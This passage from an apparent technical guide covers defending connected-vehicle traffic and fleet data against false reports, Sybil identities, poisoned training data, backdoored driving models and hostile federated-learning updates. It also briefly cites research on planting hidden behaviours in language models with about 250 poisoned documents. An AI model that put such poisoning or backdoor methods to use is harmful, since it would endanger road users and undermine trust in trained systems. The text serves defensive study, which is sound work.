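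| 4 | The message and the receiver's own sensors | Radar places the car somewhere else | A false position beyond the sensors' range |
| 5 | The message and other types of message or other senders | Two cars claim the same place | Several false senders that agree |

A car travelling at 5 km/h covers 1.4 metres per second. If a car reports that speed but its reported positions are 14 metres apart after one second, the report fails a class 2 check. If the sender has falsified the positions to match the speed, the receiver needs evidence from another source.

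For hazard warnings, a server can also check whether the sender was within sight of the event and whether the event is likely at that time and place. ETSI gives the example of a traffic-jam warning between midnight and 6 am, which is very unlikely on a normal road. But a crash can block a road at 3 am, so the server should look for confirmation of an unlikely warning rather than delete it. The ETSI standard suggests notifying a human operator when a set of warnings differs greatly from the usual pattern.

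The interoperability tests from ETSI (2023) cover detectors in classes 1 and 2 but none in the other three. A supplier that passes them has shown that its system can find contradictions in one sender's messages, but not that it can detect a sender whose false messages are consistent.

### Twenty reports from the same road

The server can also compare the report with others from the same stretch of road. Suppose it receives 20 reports in a minute, of which 16 say 50 km/h and 4 say 5 km/h. The mean is

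(16 · 50 + 4 · 5) / 20 = 41 km/h

The median is the middle value when the reports are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the number of reports is even. Here it is still 50. Each additional report that changes from 50 to 5 lowers the mean by 2.25 km/h, but the median doesn't change until half the reports are false. With 9 false reports out of 20, the median is 50; with 10, it is 27.5; and with 11, it is 5.

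Honest speeds vary, so in practice even a few false reports can move the median slightly. If the 16 honest reports ran evenly from 42 to 57 km/h, their median would be 49.5, and the four false reports would lower it to 47.5, an error small enough for most purposes.

The median can also be wrong when every report is true. The four slow cars may be the first to reach the end of a queue, and a server that relies on the median would send no warning to the cars behind them. The server should use the median to estimate the general speed but examine the slow reports separately. If they all come from the same 50 metres of road, a queue is a plausible explanation, and the server can try to confirm it with a camera or another car.

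### One sender posing as many vehicles

An attacker needs more false reports than honest ones to control the median. Recruiting 17 drivers to outnumber 16 honest cars would be difficult, but one sender may be able to pose as 17 vehicles. Researchers call this a Sybil attack. On a quiet road with three honest cars, four false identities are enough. If the server counts each identity as a separate vehicle, no method of averaging the reports can prevent this.

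Certificates make identities harder to invent, but privacy rules weaken this protection. Cars sign their messages with short-term pseudonym certificates and change them regularly so that nobody can use the messages to track a car. If several certificates are valid at the same time, a compromised car can sign as several vehicles. Navigation apps on phones usually have no vehicle certificates.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) describes a 2020 demonstration in which someone put mobile devices running Google Maps in a cart and pulled it slowly along a street. The system registered severe congestion and routed vehicles away from the area. The demonstration needed no false values. The devices were real and moving slowly, so honest position and speed readings would have passed every check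 on a single sender, but the system mistakenly treated each device as a vehicle.

A road sensor that counts vehicles would have shown that the street was empty. A server could also look for devices that stay within a metre or two of each other for several minutes, although passengers on a bus produce the same pattern. The demonstration is old and does not show how Google Maps would respond today.

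Recent detectors identify false vehicles by looking for similar paths. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Khan, Utsho and Jahan, 2026) uses the Fréchet distance to measure how far apart two paths are, then groups vehicles with similar paths. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, if neither turned back. The paper reports that this method detects 99% of false vehicles in sparse areas, where earlier methods struggled because they needed many roadside stations and vehicles nearby.

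Honest cars in the same lane also follow nearly the same path. Khan and colleagues blame this overlap for the high false-alarm rates of earlier methods, so an assessor should ask for the false-alarm rate in a dense queue as well as the detection rate on an empty road. A detector that finds one type of attack may also miss another. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) considers four types, including one that imitates congestion and one that replays old data.

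Much of this evidence comes from simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) still uses VeReMi, an established set of simulated messages, and selects cases with constant, shifted and random positions, random speeds, and delayed messages. A car that reports a random position in each message is much easier to catch than one that reports a smooth but false slowdown, so a high score on such data is little evidence that a detector would catch the false slowdown.

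### Roadside sensors as a second source

In 2018, Chen, Yin and colleagues, in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, investigated how much damage one authenticated vehicle could do. They studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets green times from the positions and speeds that vehicles report. In earlier tests, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6%. The researchers simulated a junction in which one vehicle had a valid certificate but sent false data. Total delay rose by up to 68.1%, which more than cancelled the benefit:

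(1 − 0.266) · (1 + 0.681) = 1.234

The junction performed 23.4% worse than it did without the system. Delay increased more when only some vehicles were connected, because the controller had to estimate the others from little data. With three-quarters of vehicles connected, delay rose by 182%. In one simulated jam, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

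The controller's design made a large difference. When all vehicles were connected and the controller planned further ahead, delay rose by only 4.8%. These results come from simulations of an old system, but they suggest a test for current ones. The operator can remove each vehicle's data in turn and measure how much the signal plan changes.

Chen and colleagues proposed checking vehicle reports against roadside sensors, because an attacker cannot easily control the sensors. Shen, Wan and colleagues later built a detector that does this, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. Its main difficulty is that a traffic camera covers about 100 metres, while vehicles' radio messages typically travel more than 300.

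For vehicles beyond the cameras, the detector uses a reference model of how one car follows another. The expected spacing is

s = v · τ + d

where v is the free-flow speed, τ the driver's reaction time and d the stopping distance between the cars. At 50 km/h, with τ = 1.5 seconds and d = 8 metres, the following car should be about 29 metres behind. The detector starts with cars that the cameras can see and works outwards, predicting where each car should be from the one in front. The residual between the reported and predicted states gives a suspicion score. A large residual is not proof, because a cautious driver may leave a wider gap. The detector therefore recalculates the signal plan without the most suspicious vehicles to find out which of them affect the total delay.

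In simulation, the detector caught at least 95% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 7%. In live operation, it has to wait for unconnected cars to come into view, but six seconds was enough to include most of them. A traffic signal can tolerate that delay because the simulated jams took about 18 minutes to build up, though the same delay would make a steering monitor useless. The false-positive rate is acceptable if the controller only ignores a flagged vehicle for one signal plan, but it would be far too high for revoking certificates automatically.

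Wang (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, applied the same idea to estimating queue lengths from vehicles' travel times. The defence compares these travel times with secured data from detectors in the road. It uses an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that can be separated from the rest in only a few splits. In simulation, this simple method was effective against false data once it had the secured measurements.

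### When the roadside sensors are wrong too

Roadside sensors can also fail or come under an attacker's control. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) examined traffic forecasts when a few sensors in a road network give false readings. The most damaging readings resembled real congestion, with speeds that fell smoothly and agreed with those at neighbouring sensors. A forecasting model that rejected such patterns would also reject real traffic jams.

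Zhang found that the error on the targeted roads rose several-fold while the average error across the network barely changed. For example, if a network has 200 sensors with an average error of 3 mph, and the error at three of them rises to 15 mph, the network average rises only to 3.18 mph. An operator who watches only this average would see nothing unusual, so an assessor should ask for the errors on individual roads.

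Zhang's detector compares each sensor's readings with those from sensors upstream and downstream and looks for changes too abrupt for traffic. It keeps suspicious readings but passes a suspicion score to the forecasting model, which learns to give them less weight. This improved on the best alternative, training the model on attacked data, in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the detector, which makes the result more convincing than a test against a fixed set of attacks. In a minority of cases, the attacker could still exploit the added component.

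Eghtesad and colleagues also train their detector against an attacker who adapts to it. They point out that false travel times cause real congestion when cars reroute, so the detector has to distinguish the false data from the congestion it causes. Their model assumes that an alarm stops the attack completely. They suggest that in practice a server could block data from untrusted sources and return to historical averages and trusted sensors. This is a reasonable fallback for an hour, but historical averages don't reflect a crash that happened ten minutes ago.

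### Reporting a sender that misbehaves

A vehicle or roadside station that finds a contradiction can report the sender to a misbehaviour authority. Under the ETSI standard, the report must include the suspicious message, the checks it failed and any other evidence those checks require. The reporting vehicle signs and encrypts the report. The authority then investigates and decides how to respond.

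Including the original signed message makes false accusations harder, because an accuser cannot forge another car's signature. But the authority cannot independently verify some evidence, such as an accuser's radar reading that contradicts the message. If two cars report being in the same place, the messages alone do not show which report is false. The authority therefore needs reports from several vehicles, and it must make sure that one sender is not posing as several.

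To protect privacy, the standard requires that the authority be unable to use the reports to connect a car's pseudonyms with its long-term identity. An investigator who suspects that ten apparent vehicles are one car therefore has to ask another part of the system to link the pseudonyms.

The authority's strongest measure is to revoke the sender's certificates. Vehicles and roadside stations reject certificates on a revocation list, and issuing authorities give no new ones to senders on a denylist. ETSI does not treat reporting to the authority as a real-time process. A car may store its report until it has a connection, perhaps at a charging station, and does not wait for a decision. Revocation can stop the sender from misleading servers later, but the server itself has to deal with false traffic reports that arrive before then.

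### What the car's own monitors can add

A car often has evidence about its own faults before anyone else does. The ETSI standard assumes that vehicles check their outgoing messages, so a car could use the alarms from its integrity checks to withhold reports or mark them as suspect.

The mark should identify the component at fault. If the hash of the driving model is wrong, the car's satellite position may still be correct, but any hazard the model detected is doubtful. If the positioning monitor detects a fault, the server should discard the position but can still use a warning that the road is icy, provided it has the car's rough location. A corrupted model may also make a car drive slowly on an empty road, in which case the reported speed is true but the server should not count it as evidence of congestion.

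The car also has to correct reports it sent before the alarm, which can mean about 16 status messages if it hashes the model every five seconds. When the alarm comes, the car can send the server the time of its last successful check, and the server can then re-evaluate everything that depended on the model after that time.

It is usually better for a car to mark a suspect report than to withhold it. Suppose 20 cars drive into thick fog and the monitors in 18 of them raise an alarm. If those 18 cars stop reporting, the server receives only two reports and may register the road as nearly empty. If they mark their reports instead, the server receives 18 alarms from the same place, which are good evidence of a hazard. A car that stops in its lane after an alarm must also report its position, because it is now an obstacle.

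A compromised car can report that it is healthy, so the server should give less weight to a report that comes with an alarm but never give extra weight to a report because it has no alarm. Remote attestation is harder to fake than the car's own health report, but it checks the software, not the accuracy of the sensors.

Other cars and roadside units can catch some errors that a car cannot detect itself. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the detections from several of these observers. If five have a clear view of the same cyclist and only four report the cyclist, the fifth probably has a fault. The proposal contains no test results. It recommends using monitors both inside and outside the car, because an outside monitor is independent of the car's computer but has access to fewer signals and may respond too slowly for safety.

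### When the server misleads the cars

False information can also travel from servers to cars. If an attacker corrupts a server or a shared map, or if the server accepts a false report, the error can reach thousands of properly working cars at once.

A false traffic jam can create a real one. Eghtesad and colleagues use a standard formula for the travel time on a road:

W = f · (1 + b · (n / c)ᵖ)

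Here f is the travel time on an empty road, n is the number of vehicles, c is the capacity, and b and p determine how strongly congestion slows traffic. With the commonly used values b = 0.15 and p = 4, a side road that takes 5 minutes when empty takes 5.75 minutes at capacity. If the server diverts enough cars onto the road to double that traffic, the trip takes 17 minutes.

Diverting traffic also removes the honest cars whose reports would contradict a false one. In the example with 16 honest cars and 4 false reports, the median stayed within the range of honest speeds. If the server acts on the false reports anyway and 13 honest cars take another route, the 4 false reports outnumber the 3 honest ones left, and the median falls to 5 km/h. A server should therefore confirm a jam with a fixed sensor or a trusted vehicle before it diverts most of the traffic.

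The car should verify the signature and age of everything it receives. Because a corrupted server can put a valid signature on false data, the car also needs to compare the content with its own sensor readings.

| Data from the server | Local check | Response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lane map | Lane lines and kerbs from cameras and lidar | Follow the visible road at a lower speed |
| Speed limit | Signs and the clear distance ahead | Use the lower speed |
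| Signal is green | Camera view of the light and the junction | Do not enter while the camera shows red |
| Hazard ahead | Radar, lidar and cameras | Slow gently and keep looking |
| Road closed or congested | Signs and the car's own speed | Report the difference to the server |

The table follows the principle that outside data can make a car more cautious but cannot make it ignore a danger that its own sensors detect. Caution can still cause harm if a false warning makes a thousand cars brake hard. A car should therefore use emergency braking only when its own sensors show evidence of danger, and slow gradually when a warning is unconfirmed.

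Researchers have tested these reactions less than they have tested detection. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that studies often run detectors on simulated messages recorded beforehand, so the cars never respond to what they receive. Its own simulation follows a false message through the receiving car's decision and command to the effect on traffic. Unlike a detection rate alone, such a test can show whether one undetected message causes a slight slowdown or a collision.

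## Keeping corrupted records out of the fleet database

A false record in the fleet database can do harm for years, whereas a traffic server can discard a false report within minutes. Engineers may train several driving models on the false record before anyone notices the error.

Suppose a workshop installs the wrong calibration file in 40 cars. Their lidars now measure every distance 10% too long, so a van 20 metres ahead appears in the logs at 22 metres. If engineers use these logs to train a camera-based model to judge distances, the model may learn to brake too late, and the next update will spread the error to cars that never visited the workshop.

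### From the car to the training set

A log goes through eight steps before it can change how other cars drive.

| Step | Check | Failure that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compare the recordings that alarms select with a random sample | A failure that triggers no recording |
| Signing | The car signs each recording and its number | False readings from a faulty sensor |
| Upload | The server verifies signatures and looks for missing numbers | Events that the car never recorded |
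| Validation | Software checks units, ranges and agreement between sensors | A false value that looks ordinary |
| Quarantine | The recording waits for late alarms and workshop findings | A fault that comes to light after the wait |
| Labelling | Two people or programs label the recording independently | A mistake that both make |
| Training | Engineers compare models trained with and without the new batch | A change that appears only in rare situations |
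| Release | The model drives in simulation and on held-out clean data | A situation that no test contains |

In the example, one of the 40 cars brakes hard behind the van, which triggers the recorder to save 20 seconds of driving. A security chip in the car signs the recording. The valid signature shows that the recording is authentic, but the distances in it are still wrong because they came from a faulty sensor.

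Validation is more likely to find the error. Naveed and colleagues list wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the problems that degrade a model, and note that bugs in the data pipeline can cause them. A range check would catch a speed in the wrong units if the resulting value were impossible, but it would accept the van at 22 metres because that is an ordinary distance.

A motion check can detect a miscalibrated lidar. When a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 14 metres per second, the measured distance should shrink by 14 metres each second, but a lidar that overstates distances by 10% records 15.4. One recording may not be enough to detect this error. If noise normally makes the ratio of measured to expected change vary by 8% between recordings, a 10% error is not unusual. Averaging 100 independent recordings from the same car reduces the normal variation to 0.8%, which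 makes the error clear. Validation software should therefore test each car and each sensor over time, as well as each recording.

Holding new recordings in quarantine leaves time to find faults that take longer to detect before anyone trains on the data. If a car's hash check fails, for example, the database can mark the recordings made since the last successful check. A longer quarantine catches more faults but delays useful data. Suppose recordings wait 30 days and an inspection finds that a car has been using the wrong calibration file for 50 days. The recordings from the last 30 days are still in quarantine, but those from the first 20 have already been released.

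Independent labelling is better at catching carelessness than deception. In the staged events that Dede and colleagues describe, two honest reviewers could both label the near-copy of a stop sign as "do not stop". A program that takes its distance labels from the lidar would repeat the lidar's 10% error in every label.

The release test can also repeat the error if its recordings come from the same cars. Held-out clean data are recordings that engineers keep out of training and check by other means. To check distances, they could measure the positions of parked vehicles with surveying equipment. Ordinary fleet uploads should never enter this set automatically.

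### Provenance records and tamper-evident logs

Engineers need a recording's history to trace its effects if it turns out to be bad. A provenance record should identify the car, the sensors and their calibration files, the driving model's hash, the trigger, the validation results, the labeller, and every dataset that includes the recording. It should also mark recordings from deliberate fault tests so that they stay out of the normal driving data.

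These histories are useful only if nobody can quietly rewrite them. A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Here H is a hash function, and each new hash hₙ depends on the current record and the previous hash. If someone changes entry 500 out of 10,000, its hash changes, and so do the 9,500 after it. An intruder who controls the whole database could recalculate them all, so the manufacturer should regularly sign the latest hash and store a copy with a separate organisation. The recalculated chain would then no longer match the stored hash.

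The hash chain protects only what the software writes into it. It does not show that a sensor was wrong, or that a compromised recorder left out an event before the first hash. An intruder can also delete entries made since the last external copy without detection, so the interval between copies determines how much history can be lost this way.

### What alarm-based uploads leave out

If the monitor's alarms decide which recordings a car uploads, the database inherits the monitor's blind spots.

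Suppose the monitor catches 60% of the driving model's failures. In a month with 1,000 failures, the cars upload recordings of the 600 that set off an alarm and overwrite the other 400. Every failure in the database then has an alarm, so the monitor appears to catch all of them. Now suppose engineers train a new model on these recordings, and it has half as many of the failures that the monitor catches but just as many of those it misses. The next month has 300 failures with an alarm and 400 without, so the monitor catches only 43% of failures, but it still appears to catch 100% in the database.

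Random sampling exposes the missing failures. If the cars upload a random 1% of all driving, the sample will contain about 10 of the original 1,000 failures, of which about 4 had no alarm. That is too few for a good estimate, since 6 alarms in 10 failures is compatible with coverage between 26% and 88%. Estimating coverage to within about 10 percentage points takes more than 90 failures, so the fleet would have to sample over 9% of its driving or keep sampling 1% for more than nine months. Someone also has to find the failures in many hours of uneventful video without the monitor's help.

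A second trigger, such as hard braking or an intervention by a remote worker, makes this easier and can also show how many failures the monitor misses. Suppose hard braking reveals 200 failures, and the monitor raised an alarm for 120 of them. If the two triggers are independent, the monitor catches about 60% of all failures, so its 600 alarms imply a total of about 1,000. But both triggers may respond to the same obvious cases, which would make the estimate too low. If the monitor had caught 160 of the 200, for example, the estimate would have been only 750.

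In shadow mode, a candidate model runs in the car without controlling it. Software compares its choices with those of the driver, or of the released model in a driverless car, and large disagreements also trigger an upload. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* that Tesla announced its shadow mode after a 2016 crash in which Autopilot failed to detect a white-sided lorry against a bright sky.

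A disagreement between models does not show which choice was better, and two models trained on the same logs may agree while both fail to detect a pedestrian. The candidate model's choices also never affect what happens next on the road, so engineers have to test them in a closed-loop simulation.

Aslam and colleagues' monitor checks whether a camera network and a lidar network in the same car detect the same objects around it. In the wider development process they follow, engineers use the logged disagreements to improve the next version. They tested the monitor on a model car in a laboratory. Like other comparisons of two systems, the monitor would miss an object that neither network detects.

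### When the monitor learns from the fleet

Engineers can use field recordings to retrain the monitor as well as the driving model. The autoencoder monitor SelfOracle raised false alarms partly because its training data contained too few examples of some normal scenes. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella (2022) reduced these alarms without asking people to label images.

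They used the car's behaviour to decide which alarms were probably false. In one version, an alarm counted as false if the simulated car stayed close to the centre of the road, and in another, if the driving model's output varied little under Monte Carlo dropout. They then retrained the monitor, giving more weight to images it had reconstructed badly.

With the road-centre rule and one of the larger autoencoders, the monitor falsely flagged an average of 3 images per track in sunny weather, down from 149. It predicted 91% of failures in rain, up from 73%. These results come from only three simulated tracks and one kind of bad weather.

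The method assumes that a scene is normal if the car drives well in it. Suppose moisture slowly builds up inside a camera housing. On straight roads the car still stays in its lane, so the software counts the monitor's alarms as false and trains the monitor to accept misty images. At the first sharp bend, the driving model may fail without a warning from the monitor. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that retraining can make a monitor less sensitive in this way, though they did not see it happen in their experiments.

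Retraining can change a monitor too gradually for anyone to notice. If each retraining raises the alarm threshold by 10%, the threshold more than doubles after eight rounds, although no version differs much from the one before. Engineers should compare every new monitor with both the original and its predecessor. They should also keep a fixed set of recorded faults that each version must still detect, and never use it for training.

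Other evidence can help select the recordings. Cars with a failed hash check or a disagreement between sensors should not supply examples of normal driving. If many alarms from one car look false, a technician should inspect its camera before engineers retrain the monitor on those recordings. Stocco and Tonella also suggest keeping an archive of older data, so that a monitor does not adapt only to the latest conditions.

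### Poisoned driving data

In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds, deletes or alters records so that a model trained on them behaves wrongly. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that an attacker can keep the altered dataset statistically close to the original so that it passes validation.

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, show that a poisoned model can look normal. They studied a system in which a world model predicts how the scene ahead will develop, and a planner uses that prediction to choose the car's path. They poisoned only the world model's data. When an oncoming delivery rider in yellow appeared, the world model predicted that the rider would vanish, and the planner drove on as if the road were clear.

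The system made both errors in 86.2% of the test cases with the rider when 5% of the training clips were poisoned, in 70.0% when 2.5% were, and in 12.5% when none were. On ordinary scenes, both poisoned models scored slightly better than the unpoisoned one on the quality of predicted images and the accuracy of planned paths, so a manufacturer choosing among the three on clean test data would have released a poisoned model.

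Shuai and colleagues tested no defence. Checking the recorded paths would not have exposed the problem, because the paths were correct. Object-tracking software might have detected that riders vanished while in plain view. Tests with similar road users could also have given a warning, since the 5% model made both errors in 24.6% of cases with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. The researchers used recordings and a single open-source system, so the results do not show how often a real car would crash.

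Other work suggests that inspecting images is not enough. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the movements of nearby vehicles trigger the hidden behaviour, so no single image has to look strange. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports a high success rate for attacks that use natural-looking changes to the scene. Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, found that small edits to recorded demonstrations can compromise a model that learns by imitating them.

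It is unclear whether the number of poisoned recordings matters more than their share. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models had far more training data. Nobody appears to have published the same test on driving data. Shuai and colleagues varied the share of poisoned clips but not the size of the model or the dataset.

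If the finding did apply to driving, large fleets would be less safe than their size suggests. In a dataset of 28,130 training records, like the one Shuai and colleagues used, 250 corrupted recordings would make up 0.9%. In a database of 10 million, they would make up 0.0025%, and a small random inspection would probably miss all of them. Provenance records would be more useful, because they could show that most of the suspicious recordings came from a few cars or one labelling contractor.

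### Sending model updates instead of recordings

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of a shared model on its own recordings. It then sends its proposed changes to the weights, called an update, to a server that combines the updates from many cars. Keeping the recordings in the cars protects privacy and reduces uploads, but it also prevents the manufacturer from validating, quarantining or relabelling them.

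As with speed reports, a few false values can distort a plain average. If five cars propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 20 to one weight, the average is 4.8. Robust aggregation methods, such as the median and the trimmed mean, limit the influence of unusual updates. Here the median is 1.0, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is about 1.03. Neither method would reliably exclude a hostile car that proposed 1.1, and many such small changes could add up over hundreds of rounds.

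Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, used images of traffic lights to test 14 ways of combining vehicles' model updates against seven poisoning attacks. Five of the 20 simulated vehicles were hostile. The table compares the final accuracy of five methods. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble the server's own update. FoolsGold bases its weights on the similarity between the vehicles' past updates.

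| Method | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.74% | 51.30% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.45% | 98.26% |
| FLTrust | 98.60% | 98.18% |
| Krum | 98.38% | 84.31% |
| FoolsGold | 51.20% | 45.88% |

Plain averaging stayed above 97% accuracy under the other six attacks, so a manufacturer that tested only one or two of them could easily have considered it safe. FoolsGold failed even without an attack, so a defence can do as much damage as an attack. The attack that defeated plain averaging is also designed to plant a hidden behaviour, and the final accuracy does not show whether that behaviour survived in the models that scored well.

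Robust aggregation did much worse when the models had to drive. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated vehicles on a motorway by trial and error. Without an attack, every drive was collision-free. Under an attack that adapted to the defence, the share of collision-free drives fell to 14.5% with plain averaging, 11.5% with the median, 7.1% with the trimmed mean and 13.7% with Krum.

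The likely reason is that honest updates differ more in this kind of training, because each vehicle learns from its own sequence of choices and results. If updates from honest vehicles range from −5 to 7, an attacker's update of 7 is no longer unusual. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows the server's method and every vehicle's update, so the results describe a worst case.

Zhang and colleagues' method, SecApp, keeps an update as a candidate only if more than half of all updates lie within a set distance of it. It then chooses a central update and uses it to decide which of the others to average. They report that SecApp outperformed existing defences across thirteen attacks. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the vehicles are hostile. Even then, it guarantees only that training will settle at a point where small changes no longer improve the score,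 which does not ensure a low collision rate.

Another defence examines the training data inside each car. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) studied a model that separates honest messages between vehicles from malicious ones. Each hostile vehicle poisoned 10% of its honest samples without changing their labels. As the number of hostile vehicles grew, the attack succeeded more often, but accuracy on ordinary data barely changed.

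The defence gives every sample labelled honest a suspicion score. The score rises if the sample resembles known malicious ones, has extreme values, lies among malicious neighbours, conflicts with the model's prediction or has many near-copies. The software relabels the most suspicious samples and removes some of the others. In the simulations, this kept the attack's success rate low. The software runs in the cars, so it can help only if the attacker has corrupted the data but not the program that checks them. The manufacturer could use remote attestation to check that the approved program is running.

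All these methods also depend on the number of hostile participants, which one sender can inflate by posing as many cars. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) combines robust aggregation with provenance records for the updates. It also recommends watching for changes in accuracy across the fleet, in case there are more hostile cars than the method can tolerate. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) examines cars that exchange updates directly. This removes the central server, which is a single point of failure but also the obvious place to keep a complete history.

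### Recalling a bad batch

The inspection on day 50 finds the wrong calibration file in the 40 cars. If each car uploaded ten recordings a day, the bad batch contains 20,000. Of these, 12,000 are still in quarantine and 8,000 have left it. Engineers have used 5,000 of the 8,000, with 4,700 in a training set and 300 in a test set.

The engineers first search the provenance records for the calibration file, because other workshops may have installed it too. They block the affected recordings and stop any training that uses them. Then they trace everything that depends on the batch.

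| What the batch reached | Connection | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Training set 12 | It contains 4,700 of the recordings | Build a new version without them |
| Test set | It contains 300 of the recordings | Remove them and repeat the tests |
| Driving model A | Engineers trained it on set 12 | Withdraw it and train a replacement |
| Driving model B | Its training started from model A's weights | Train it again from a clean starting point |
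| Labelling program | It learned distances from set 12 | Retrain it and redo its labels |
| Monitor | Its latest version learned from set 12 | Restore the previous version |

Model B is easy to overlook because its own training data may be clean. Deleting the recordings does not repair model A or model B, because the recordings' effect remains in the weights of both.

The quickest remedy for the cars on the road is to roll them back to the last driving model that does not depend on the batch. The manufacturer can do this only if it has kept the old model, its matching monitor and its test results. The old model may have a fault that model A corrected, so the engineers have to compare the two risks first. If they keep model A for a few days, they can make the cars leave larger gaps in the meantime.

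The size of the batch is a poor measure of the risk. In a training set of 2 million recordings, 4,700 are only about 0.2%, and the average error may hardly change. But if the 40 cars supplied most of the recordings of one snowy city, model A may misjudge distances mainly in snow. The engineers should test it in the conditions that the batch covers, against independently measured distances.

A recall takes more work in federated learning, because the manufacturer never had the recordings. To exclude the 40 cars and repeat the training, it needs a saved copy of the shared model from before the first bad update and a record of which cars contributed to each later update. Reusing the old updates is not enough, because the cars computed them from a model that already contained the error.

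An assessor can test the recall process before a fault occurs by choosing a recording at random and asking the manufacturer to list every dataset, model and test result that depends on it. If the list takes three weeks to produce, a corrupted model could stay on the road for at least that long while engineers look for the source of the corruption.

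## Using fleet performance figures as safety evidence

Manufacturers also use the fleet database to argue that their cars are safe, usually by claiming fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. A missing or false record can undermine that claim even if engineers never train a model on it.

### How a crash rate is built

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a given severity divided by the miles driven. Analysts compare it with a benchmark, the rate for human drivers on similar roads. An error in the crash count, the mileage or the benchmark can change the result.

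| Part of the comparison | Example of an error | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Crash count, through loss | A gentle impact leaves no record | The fleet looks safer than it is |
| Crash count, through delay | A passenger reports a neck injury six weeks later | Recent months look too safe |
| Severity | The manufacturer files a hospital visit as property damage | The injury rate is too low |
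| Miles | The total includes miles that a human drove | The rate is too low |
| Benchmark | The human figure omits crashes that police never recorded | The fleet looks worse than it is |
| Publication | A company publishes only its best months | The fleet looks safer than it is |

Police records can greatly understate the human crash rate used as a benchmark. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated in 2023 that police have no record of about 32% of injury crashes. If police data show 0.35 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, the true rate would be about 0.51 (0.35 / 0.68). The higher figure is the appropriate comparison for a fleet that records every crash.

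The human benchmark also has to reflect the mix of roads the fleet drives on. If human drivers have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.1 on freeways, and split their miles equally between the two, their average is 0.3. A robotaxi fleet that drives 90% of its miles on city streets and the rest on freeways needs a benchmark of 0.46. This mix can change quickly. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo stopped driving on US freeways in November 2026, after California barred its cars from them because several had entered construction zones. A benchmark that includes freeways doesn't fit the miles Waymo has driven since then.

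### Zero crashes in 10 million miles

Suppose a fleet records no injury crashes in 10 million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is

3 / 10 = 0.30 per million miles

If the benchmark is 0.35, the company can claim with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Now suppose its records miss 20% of such crashes. The 10 million miles then provide only as much evidence as 8 million miles with complete records, and the limit becomes

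3 / (10 · 0.8) = 0.375 per million miles

This is above the benchmark, so the data no longer support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers, though they do not show that the cars are more dangerous. The claim loses its support once the company's records miss more than about 14% of injury crashes.

Overcounting the miles makes this worse. If test drivers drove 1 million of the 10 million miles by hand, the limit is 0.33 with complete records and 0.42 with 20% of crashes missing. The company can then miss only about 5% of injury crashes. Smaller errors are easy to make. A tyre that has lost 6 millimetres of tread turns nearly 2% more often per mile, so a distance based on wheel turns will be too long by about the same amount.

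One late correction can matter more than either error. If the company later learns that a single crash injured a passenger, its count rises from zero to one and the upper limit rises from 0.30 to 0.47, even if every other record is perfect.

### What companies must report in the United States

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lists the manufacturers and operators that must report crashes. It was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires three years after issue. It covers a crash if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash also counts if the car's steering or braking contributed to someone else's collision, even if the car itself touched nothing.

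A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needed towing. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo informed the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

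Companies must report less severe crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, so a minor crash on 1 October may not reach the agency until 15 November. Below that amount, a company must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025, so a fall in reported minor crashes after June of that year is weak evidence of better driving.

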